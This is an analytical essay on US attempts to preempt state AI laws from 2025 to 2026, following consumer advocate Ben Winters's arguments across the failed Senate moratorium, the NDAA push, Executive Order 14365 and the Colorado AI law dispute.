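# Ben Winters on federal preemption of state AI laws after the 2025 reconciliation fight

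## Ben Winters, federal preemption and the failed ban of summer 2025

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Since the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to use it, or something close to it, against state laws on artificial intelligence. Ben Winters, a lawyer who directs AI and data privacy work at the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), has persistently criticized those efforts. The first was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill and the Senate removed on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters then tried again through the annual defense bill, an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025, and new legislative proposals in 2026.

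### Winters and his organization

The Consumer Federation of America (CFA), founded in 1968, is an association of nonprofit consumer organizations. Its nearly 250 members include advocacy groups, credit unions, labor unions, public power utilities, and state and local consumer protection agencies. Such agencies enforce state law, so some CFA members could lose powers if Congress preempted it.

Winters joined the Consumer Federation of America in October 2024. According to its staff profile, *Ben Winters*, he had been senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, where he led the project on AI and human rights. He had also worked on algorithmic harm at the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division.

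In January 2025, Winters started a fortnightly newsletter on AI and privacy policy in the states. In the first issue, *CFA State AI & Privacy Update # 1* (2025), he described existing state technology law as "a bit of a muddy patchwork" and complained that many of the twenty state privacy laws then on the books favored industry. A month later, in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025), he faulted a broad AI bill from Virginia's legislature for its loopholes and loose definitions. He opposes efforts in Congress to take away the states' power to write AI laws, though he plainly does not like everything the states produce.

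### Preemption with and without a replacement

The Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it over any conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two kinds of preemption. Preemption is express when the text of a federal statute or regulation displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer that result from a federal law's structure and purpose, either because federal rules fill the whole field or because state law conflicts with them. A conflict exists when nobody could comply with both, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

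In each case, courts look for Congress's purpose. They sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' ordinary powers over health, safety and welfare, though the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly. A federal rule that displaces state law must come from the Constitution, an act of Congress, or a regulation that an agency issues under authority Congress gave it. A president's order is none of these, so it cannot preempt state law by itself, as Butler (2025) pointed out in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*.

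Congress can set a federal floor of minimum protections that states may exceed, a ceiling that forbids them to go further, or a mix of the two, and it usually offers something in exchange for what it takes away. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history published by the Carnegie Endowment, describe how Congress came to regulate car exhaust. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, other states began to consider their own, and the carmakers, who had fought regulation, asked for a national standard. Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, with a waiver for California. For nutrition labels, Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change.

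A moratorium here means a ban on passing or enforcing state AI laws for a set period, with or without federal rules to replace them. The 2025 version would still have counted as express preemption, but it was unusual in having no federal replacement. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress does not typically preempt state laws without replacing them, and that agreeing on a federal rule often helps settle which state powers should be removed.

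Defenders of the ban had precedents of their own. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the free-market R Street Institute, cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred state rules that kept companies out of the telephone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from singling out online commerce for taxes. These examples show that Congress has preempted state laws without replacing them with a new tax or regulatory regime. But they are only loosely comparable to a ban on state AI laws, since a tax on internet access does not protect anyone from a faulty product. The Internet Tax Freedom Act also undermines the idea that the AI ban would be a pause, because Congress made that act permanent in 2016.

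There is a separate dispute over whether Congress may do this at all. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to pass a law, and that valid preemption must rest on a federal law governing private actors. Fu and Phillips-Robins read this as requiring some federal scheme that regulates private conduct. In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs disagrees. He argues that Congress need only give people and companies a federal right not to be subject to state AI laws, and that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause on the ground that the accompanying federal rules were too limited. Riggs nonetheless thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea. Winters argued in 2025 from policy and democratic principle and did not rely on *Murphy*, so his argument still holds even if Riggs is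 right about the law.

### What the ban would have displaced

In *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* (2025), Kara Williams, a law fellow at EPIC, and Winters discussed Colorado's 2024 AI law at greater length than any other example. By their account, the law as it stood in May 2025 covered automated systems used in life-altering decisions, such as access to housing or health care. Companies would have to tell people when such a system was in use, explain its decisions, run a risk management program and assess the system's impact. People could correct their personal data and, in certain cases, appeal.

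Williams and Winters thought this required very little of companies, while Fu and Phillips-Robins called it a significant expansion of regulation. Discrimination law usually imposes liability after someone has been harmed, and mainly on the landlord or employer, whereas Colorado placed duties on software developers before anyone had used their product. The two descriptions are compatible, because paperwork can be light for each firm and still be a new kind of obligation.

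A month later, in *Senators, Vote to Remove this Dangerous AI Moratorium* (2025), a public appeal dated June 25, Winters gave a longer list. He warned that the ban would reach rules requiring companies to test whether their systems work or discriminate, bans on nonconsensual AI-made intimate images, and limits on surveillance pricing, where a seller uses sensitive personal data to set an individual's price or rent. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* describes one such testing rule, a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI tools for screening job applicants. Employers must also notify applicants and let them ask for an alternative process. The House text covered cities and counties as well as states.

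The moratorium might not have blocked everything on the list. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that, before the House vote, the drafters exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. A state that made it a crime to produce fake intimate images could therefore have kept that law under the House text. Another exception covered rules that treat AI the same way as comparable systems without AI, which would have saved some privacy and pricing laws, depending on their wording.

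A bigger difficulty is that the Senate was no longer considering a flat ban by the time Winters wrote his appeal. According to Insurance Journal (2025), its version would only have kept states that regulate AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Winters told readers that the provision would stop states from passing or enforcing any law that regulates AI. That is a fair account of the House text, apart from its exceptions, but under the Senate version a state could have kept its laws and forgone the money. The amount a state would have forgone was in doubt. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that vague drafting by the staff of Senator Ted Cruz, the provision's sponsor, gave the provision a wider reach than he publicly claimed.

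### From the House text to the 99-1 vote

Supporters put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Reconciliation bills are supposed to deal with taxes and spending, so a restriction called the Byrd rule lets senators object to provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

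Winters responded as soon as the text appeared, warning in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Dangerous Attempt by the House* (May 12, 2025) that a ten-year pause would bring more discrimination and deception. He said that state legislators needed "the ability to innovate in protecting their constituents." The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. In early June the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, tied the ban to new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a federal fund for internet networks. Senate Republicans also began to call the ban a "temporary pause." Regulatory Oversight reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that the revised ban satisfied the Byrd rule.

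Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, still opposed the ban, arguing that it would undermine state laws on child safety and privacy. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban from ten years to five and added carve-outs, meaning classes of state law that a preemption measure leaves alone. The carve-outs were conditional, and according to critics cited in PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, even the exempted laws would have been at risk if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

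The Consumer Federation of America attacked the deal the next day in *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025), calling the new text worse for the public than the old one and singling out the burden test. "Worse" is hard to defend, since the new ban was half as long and had more exemptions. The complaint about the test is stronger, because a company could have challenged a child safety law by arguing about the burden it placed on an AI system, and the carve-out would then have protected only as much as a court allowed. Winters was blunter, saying in the statement that a senator who voted to keep the provision cared more about Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg than about constituents.

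The compromise lasted about a day. Blackburn withdrew her support, citing problems with the language, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment at around 4:30 in the morning on July 1, during a long series of amendment votes. Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment.

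Winters took the result as a public victory over lobbying. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025), he said the tech lobby had been "soundly defeated" and that ordinary people could successfully challenge corporate overreach. There was real public pressure, and Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators also opposed the moratorium. But the 99-1 vote is a poor measure of how many senators opposed the idea, because even the moratorium's sponsor voted to strike it. Axios (2025) reported that Republican resistance came from senators who valued their own states' AI rules and from worry about the internet grants, and the Center for American Progress blamed drafting flaws and procedure for the defeat. Cantwell welcomed the vote partly because it left room for a national framework, according to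 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Senate had rejected one badly built ban, but federal preemption remained possible.

### The case Winters carried forward

Winters mainly argued that Congress was about to remove protections without replacing them. He and Williams noted that EPIC and CFA had asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law for over 25 years without getting one, and they saw no reason to expect better on AI. After the vote, CFA described the states as the only bodies making a meaningful attempt to protect consumers and workers. In a joint letter, 140 public interest groups, including CFA, warned that a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be unaccountable to lawmakers and the public.

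Frazier and Thierer replied that the ban would not create a legal vacuum, because laws on civil rights, defective products and deceptive business practices would still apply to AI and Congress could still legislate. This is a good answer to the joint letter's claim of total immunity, which ignored those laws. Winters's own newsletter also supports it. In January he had called the enforcement of existing law "critical" and pointed to New Jersey's guidance applying its discrimination statute to automated systems.

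This answer to Winters is weaker on Colorado. Frazier and Thierer accepted that the ban could cover a rule requiring impact assessments only from companies that use AI. It could also have covered many requirements to disclose the use of AI. General laws mostly help people who already know that something has gone wrong, and a tenant turned down by a scoring program may never learn that the program existed. So the ban would have left some protection in place but removed much of the protection that works before harm is done.

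Winters also argued that the ban served technology companies at the public's expense. The record supports him on who wanted it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the ban was the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Williams and Winters added that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself, since in their view the voluntary commitments seven AI companies made in 2023 had produced no meaningful transparency. None of this proves that the policy was wrong. Supporters also included Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's law, and they argued that uneven state rules burden startups most. Williams and Winters replied that most regulations exempt companies below a certain size. Winters called the fear of a "patchwork" of conflicting laws speculative, because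 few of the many bills introduced had passed.

His remaining objection was about federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. Williams and Winters described the states as laboratories whose successes and failures Congress could study before writing a national law. Winters stressed that the concern was bipartisan, citing 40 attorneys general, 260 state legislators and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives. Frazier and Thierer answered that states could still experiment with laws that do not single out AI. That would have limited states to testing the rules least specific to the technology.

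Yet Winters wrote in June that if fifty comprehensive state AI laws did conflict, Congress would be responsible for settling the matter with a national standard. He did not say whether that standard should be a floor or a ceiling.

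## The defense bill attempt and the dispute over a patchwork of state laws

Four and a half months after the Senate's 99-1 vote, House Republicans were looking for another bill to attach a ban on state AI laws to. On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that they were considering the yearly defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said. The Tech Oversight Project, which opposed the plan, quoted the interview in its press release *ALERT* (2025).

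President Trump backed the idea a day later. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quoted his complaint that state overregulation was threatening growth, and MeriTalk reported his request to Congress: "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill." David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the late push in Congress, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard overriding state rules.

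### Why supporters chose a must-pass bill

Congress treats the defense bill as must-pass, so party leaders often attach measures that would struggle on their own. A senator who dislikes the addition must then accept it or vote against a year's defense policy. Unlike a reconciliation bill, however, the defense bill was subject to the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI* that Republicans would need some Democratic votes there.

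Democrats tried to use the defense bill's importance as leverage against the ban. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the provision a "poison pill" and promised to block it. In a November 20 letter, Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged fellow Democrats to oppose the whole bill if it included the ban (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2025). Republican leaders could not easily ignore that threat. Everett (2025) reported on December 1, in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute sink the bill.

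Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had gone through the defense bill, and the version that Congress enacted in December 2025 has a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies. Some critics thought the subject did not belong in the bill, which Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called "wholly distinct from tech regulation," but that is not a strong objection given this record.

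The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. In *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie noted that neither the House nor the Senate had put preemption in the defense bill it passed, and that nobody had published the new provision's text or even an outline of its scope and length. If negotiators had added it to the final compromise, most members would have seen it only shortly before voting.

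Without the text, it is also hard to judge either side's claims about the provision. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, guessed from its late arrival that it would resemble the summer's moratorium. But Insurance Journal reported that some proposals in circulation would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House wanted something that "preserves states' rights." On December 4, Broadband Breakfast still could not establish what the measure would have contained (*Scalise*, 2025).

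Resistance came from both parties. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, which favors preemption, named five Republican opponents in Congress: Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy in the House, and Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley in the Senate. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also opposed it. A group of state attorneys general wrote to Congress, as did more than 280 state legislators, and members of the defense committees in both chambers resisted adding it to the defense bill. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit," though supporters were still looking at other places for it.

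Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed the sponsors for seeking preemption without a meaningful federal standard, which had united the left and the populist right for a second time. The Punchbowl interviews fit that explanation. Moderate Democrats and members of the California delegation had said they were interested in a federal AI law that overrode state laws, but would not accept a blanket pause without a federal standard first.

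Winters appears to have made no public statement about the defense bill itself. The only record is a joint letter signed by the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and his later comments. In the *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (December 12, 2025), he said that attempts to stop state regulation had "repeatedly failed in Congress" because the idea was unpopular and undemocratic "regardless of the form." The two defeats do not establish that the form was irrelevant, because Congress had rejected a ban with no federal rules attached and an addition whose text nobody had published, and several of the Democrats whose votes mattered were open to a different form.

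### The letter of November 19

CFA was one of more than 250 organizations that signed the letter, which the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress had organized. Other signatories included Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, teachers' unions, and parents' groups. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) repeated the summer coalition's claim that companies would be unaccountable, which still ignored the general laws.

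The signatories' next sentence addresses those laws and is their best argument. They wrote that preemption would in many cases make it "virtually impossible" for state regulators to learn enough about an AI system to enforce even general discrimination law or tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them. If they were right, the defenders' assurance that general laws would survive is worth much less than it seems.

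If a landlord uses a scoring program that rejects too many applicants of one race, an official trying to prove discrimination has to know that the landlord used the program, what information it weighed and how its results differed between groups. A rejected applicant sees only their own result, and the landlord and the software company hold the rest. A state rule that requires notice or an audit puts some of this information on record before anyone complains.

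But "virtually impossible" is an overstatement. State attorneys general can demand documents during an investigation, and people who sue can obtain them through the courts, so the lack of a transparency rule mainly makes it harder to start a case. The signatories gave no example of an investigation that had failed for this reason. They did cite news reports of harms that were already public, such as sexualized chatbot conversations with minors and nonconsensual deepfakes. The argument works only for decisions that are harder to see than a chatbot's messages, which a parent can read. Bias in a scoring program, for example, may not show up until thousands of applicants are compared.

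The signatories had weaker support for their claim that "this preemption language" would bar attorneys general from enforcing their own states' laws, because no language was public. The summer's ban had exempted generally applicable laws, and nobody outside the negotiations could know whether the new one would. One of their examples was an advisory from the Massachusetts attorney general on how existing consumer protection and other laws apply to AI. Two months earlier, a leading supporter of preemption had quoted the same office to show that states already had the tools they needed.

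Directly after asserting that Americans had rejected preemption "as a concept," the groups also cited a poll in which 80 percent wanted to maintain rules for AI and data security. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes the poll, a Gallup survey. It asked people to choose between the government maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Only 9 percent preferred speed, and 11 percent were unsure.

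Gallup did not explore which rules people had in mind, and the published results contain nothing about states or preemption. Someone who wanted a strict national law to replace every state law could have given the same answer as someone who wanted Congress to leave the states alone. In the same survey, 54 percent said the US government should make the rules for private AI companies, which if anything fits better with a national standard. The poll is fair evidence against removing state rules without replacing them, but Congress can learn very little from it about preemption in general.

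### Thierer's case for a national rule

In his post, Trump had called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." According to this patchwork argument, differing state AI laws make compliance too costly, so a single national rule is needed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had already made the argument in full to a House Judiciary subcommittee on September 18, 2025, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025).

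Thierer argued in part that state bills define terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision," and sometimes "artificial intelligence" itself, in different ways. A company that sells one product nationwide has to work out which definitions cover it in each state, and small firms can least afford the lawyers. Thierer cited more than 1,000 pending bills as proof of the danger. He also quoted three Democratic governors who had voiced concern about conflicting state rules: Jared Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York.

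California had almost 50 AI measures pending and New York more than 130, and Thierer argued that firms across the country would have to comply with whichever large state was strictest. States would then no longer serve as laboratories, because a state that preferred lighter rules could not really try them.

These complaints are in tension. If every company follows California's law, each faces one demanding rule instead of fifty conflicting ones, and the objection becomes that Californians chose it for everyone else. Both problems could still exist for different kinds of law. A developer of a large AI model may build to the strictest standard, while a company that sells hiring software may have to adjust its notices and audits from state to state.

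Besides another moratorium, Thierer suggested that Congress preempt state requirements for bias audits or impact assessments and state rules on the most advanced models, which a federal standards agency would oversee. States would keep their general laws and could still make rules for AI in policing, schools and elections.

### What Winters and Weiland counted

Winters published a reply on the day of the hearing. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, took on an earlier prediction of Thierer's that California and New York would now shape national AI policy. They used a database from Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab, which on August 11 contained 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. Their totals for the states Trump won in 2024 also yield the figures for the other states:

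| | Active bills | Became law | Passage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States Trump won | 448 | 136 | 30% |
| Other states | 617 | 83 | 13% |
| Total | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |

Winters and Weiland concluded that very few AI bills become law and that Republican-leaning states had enacted more of them than Democratic-leaning ones. The second finding is accurate, and it complicates the view that state AI regulation is a project of the coasts. States that Trump won produced 62 percent of the new laws, but they also make up 62 percent of all states (31 of 50). Both groups therefore passed about 4.4 laws per state, and their passage rates differ sharply because legislators in the other states introduced far more bills.

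"Very few" is a doubtful description of 21 percent. *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, puts the average for all state bills below 15 percent, so by the Vanderbilt count AI bills passed at an above-average rate. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an AI bill, and other counts would have supported Winters better. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* reports that less than 11 percent of AI bills became law, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 enacted measures, less than half the Vanderbilt total.

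Winters and Weiland also took their count before the year's lawmaking was over. They treated the remaining 846 bills as dead, but some were still moving in August. They ranked California only 12th for laws signed, although its governor signs many of the year's bills in September and October. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) shows that California's SB 53 was signed on September 29, eleven days after their article appeared. SB 53 is the kind of law Thierer had in mind, with transparency rules and whistleblower protections for developers of the most advanced models.

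Winters and Weiland were more persuasive on what the bills contained. Many bills only set up task forces or provided funding, and Winters and Weiland cited Dean Ball, a Trump White House technology official, who thought a few dozen at most were substantive regulation. They also cited a narrower list from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which in July had 56 bills that would apply to private organizations across the economy. Six of those (11 percent) had passed.

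That list leaves out laws limited to one area, such as employment or health care, as Baker Botts' *New Resource Tracks US State AI Governance Legislation* explains, even though a rule on hiring software certainly imposes costs on the companies that sell it. The six were probably not all new in 2025, because the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2024) also lists older laws such as Utah's AI Policy Act, in force since May 2024. The omission of narrower laws matters more now, because IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* described a shift in 2026 from broad bills toward specific ones on chatbots, health systems and algorithmic pricing.

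Even so, Winters was right to attack Thierer's figure of 1,000 bills, which is a poor measure of the regulation companies actually faced. An independent count, Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), identified 210 bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. Of those that would do so directly, governors had signed eleven by October and nine more were awaiting a decision.

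### What the count leaves open

The number of laws a state passes does not show how far each one reaches. California's SB 53 counts as one law, just like a law that creates a study commission, yet it applies to companies whose models people use in every state. New York's RAISE Act, another 2025 law on advanced models, also counts as one. Winters and Weiland showed that most state AI laws came from outside California and New York, but Thierer worried that a single law from either state could become the national rule. The many laws from Texas, Utah and Montana do not resolve that concern, and they may add to the problem for a company worried about differing state rules.

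A count also does not measure the cost of compliance, and the defenders had little solid evidence of their own about that cost. S&P Global (2025) reported an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, that a ten-year pause would improve the federal budget by $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. That figure is a forecast of cheaper government purchasing and extra tax revenue from an AI-driven productivity boom, and much of it depends on the boom. It does not measure what state laws cost the companies that must obey them.

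Bullock, who favors narrow preemption tied to specific federal rules, thought that the state AI laws in effect in November 2025 did not significantly burden developers or companies using AI. He regarded the fear of overregulation as speculative but legitimate, because early rules can lock a technology into a bad path. That seems a fairer reading of the evidence than Thierer's or Winters's. The burden was small so far, but the small number of enacted laws did not guarantee that it would stay small.

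Thierer also told the subcommittee that Congress could adopt new federal transparency requirements alongside preemption. These might supply much of the information that CFA and the other signatories feared regulators would lose, depending on what companies had to disclose and whether state officials could see it.

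## The December 2025 executive order and Winters's objections to it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine days after Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill. A draft had leaked in November. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, found the signed text nearly identical to it in substance, though the White House had dropped a criticism of California's SB 53 and added two mentions of children's safety.

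### What the order directs

The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns federal officials seven tasks. The dates below are based on the order's 30-day and 90-day deadlines.

| Task | Who acts | Deadline | Legal basis named in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force, to sue states | Attorney General | January 10, 2026 | Interstate commerce, existing federal regulations, or any other illegality |
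| List of "onerous" state AI laws | Secretary of Commerce | March 11, 2026 | The department's telecommunications statute |
| Conditions on leftover broadband money | Commerce, through its telecommunications agency (NTIA) | March 11, 2026 | The broadband program's statute |
| Review of other discretionary grants | All federal agencies | None | None |
| Proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list | None |
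| Policy statement on deceptive AI output | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | The FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices |
| Draft legislation | Two White House advisers | None | None |

The broadband conditions and the FCC's deadline both depend on the Commerce Department's list of state laws, which can also be used to choose targets for lawsuits and other grant conditions. At a minimum, Commerce has to list laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. States with laws on the list would lose their BEAD non-deployment funds, the federal broadband money that isn't spent on building networks. For other grants, a state could keep its money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasts.

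The draft legislation must not preempt state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or state laws on the state's own purchase and use of AI, and the advisers may add other exceptions. But Bullock noticed that these exceptions limit only the draft legislation. Nothing in the order stops the Task Force from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

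### Winters's statement

Winters answered the next day in a four-sentence statement from the Consumer Federation of America. He called the prohibition of state regulation "an unpopular, undemocratic, and dangerous idea," and the order "a last-ditch effort to prop up Big Tech" after fair methods had failed. He said the order was "unworkable" and "striving only to punish and intimidate state lawmakers" who wanted to protect their constituents. He gave no legal argument, so the fuller case against the order comes from other people.

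He had anticipated the funding conditions. On July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan. In *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the Consumer Federation of America, Winters accused the administration of trying to "revive some version of the soundly defeated AI moratorium" by tying federal funds to the absence of regulation that the FCC considered onerous. The December order did much the same, except that the Commerce Department would decide which laws were onerous.

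The term "last-ditch" fits the events less well. The draft leaked while House leaders were still trying to use the defense bill, so the White House was preparing the order alongside the effort in Congress. The administration then tried again in March 2026, when it sent Congress a legislative framework. Winters himself ended by asking for the rejection of "every future attempt."

Bullock partly agrees with Winters about the popularity of preemption. He wrote that federal AI policy is considerably more popular than stopping states from making their own, and he suspected that this was why supporters used phrases like "federal framework" as a euphemism. Votes in some state legislatures point the same way. In 2026, Minnesota and Illinois both passed AI laws almost unanimously, with Republican support.

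The charge that the order is undemocratic applies more to some parts of it than others. Asking a court whether a state law violates the Constitution is not undemocratic, even if the law is popular. The charge is stronger against the funding conditions, because Congress created the broadband program in 2021 and did not make the money depend on state AI policy. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to repeal the order, made that objection at a House hearing in June 2026. Congress had also twice declined to pass the restrictions that the president sought through the order.

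### How far the law lets the order go

The Task Force needs a constitutional or statutory ground to win a lawsuit. The first one the order names is interstate commerce. Courts read the Constitution's grant of commerce power to Congress as an implied limit on the states, known as the dormant commerce clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally doesn't violate this limit unless it is designed to favor local businesses over out-of-state ones.

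Supporters of preemption prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), about an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down even an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that state proposals such as New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to provide the promised safety benefits. Bullock replied that this is a policy judgment, and he doubted that a federal court would overrule a legislature on it. He expected the best-known state AI laws to survive, although a law that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones would probably fall.

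The order's other named ground, conflict with existing federal regulations, gave little basis for a challenge because few federal AI regulations existed. Bullock also pointed out that an affected company could bring such a case itself, and he knew of none that had done so against the most prominent state laws.

The FCC's part looks even weaker, because the Communications Act lets the agency regulate telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock describes as a staunch supporter of preemption, concluded that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed in overriding state AI laws.

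Bullock thought the funding conditions were the part of the order most likely to change what states do. More than $21 billion could count as non-deployment money. The last versions of the summer's ban would have put broadband money at risk only in states that accepted new federal funds, whereas the order puts it at risk in any state that has a law on the list.

A federal agency generally cannot add conditions to a grant without authority from Congress, and a recent case suggested how a court might rule on such conditions. The Transportation Department had required states that received its grants to help enforce immigration law. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the requirement exceeded the department's statutory authority, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

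States would find it harder to sue over broadband money. Congress exempted decisions about the program from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary. For suits under the program's own statute, it set a standard that Bullock summarizes as requiring corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that standard by arguing that the agency had acted outside the statute, but he calls this a narrow exception. He thought they would have "at least a decent chance," but that the prospect of losing the money for years might still discourage some from passing AI laws. The pressure would be greater on conservative states with small budgets and large rural populations than on California or New York.

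In the order's opening section, the administration argues that Congress should write a national standard and that somebody must "check the most onerous and excessive laws" until it does. On this view, the order preempts nothing. Officials must act within existing law, judges will decide the lawsuits, and bad state laws only become more expensive to keep. Bullock agrees that the order does not preempt any state law or purport to.

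But even on this defense, the order does much of what Winters meant by punishment. A state law counts as onerous if it conflicts with White House policy, even if it is lawful, so a state could win every lawsuit and still lose money. Winters's one overstatement was that the order strove "only" to punish and intimidate. It also calls for national legislation and a possible federal disclosure standard.

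### Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination was the only state AI law the order singled out. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, which was due to take effect on June 30. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. It argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect racial and other groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

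This argument uses neither of the grounds that the order names and would work just as well without the order. A victory could threaten other state rules on algorithmic bias but would do little against a transparency law like SB 53. The department's announcement does not mention the Task Force, and the department did not respond when a reporter asked whether the case was part of the order's program, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

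Three days later, Colorado's enforcement of its AI law was on hold. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) shows that the parties had agreed to this, though NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* presented it as a judge's decision to block the law. The magistrate judge took no position on whether the law was constitutional. Colorado promised not to act on violations occurring up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, including violations of any replacement law passed in the same session.

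The timing makes it doubtful that the Justice Department intimidated Colorado, to use Winters's word, even though Brett Shumate, who heads the department's Civil Division, wrote that the state "immediately caved." When the department joined the suit, a bill to reform the law was already expected within days (Miami Herald, 2026). Governor Jared Polis disliked the law so much that he had backed federal preemption to get rid of it. The court's order also mentions an earlier version of the motion from xAI and the state's attorney general alone, which suggests that the company and the state could have agreed on a pause without the department.

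The Colorado House passed the replacement bill by 57 votes to 6 on May 9. The bill's rules on disclosure and consumer rights in automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. Colorado did change course, and its residents will wait at least six months longer for any protection. The executive order probably added to existing pressure in the state.

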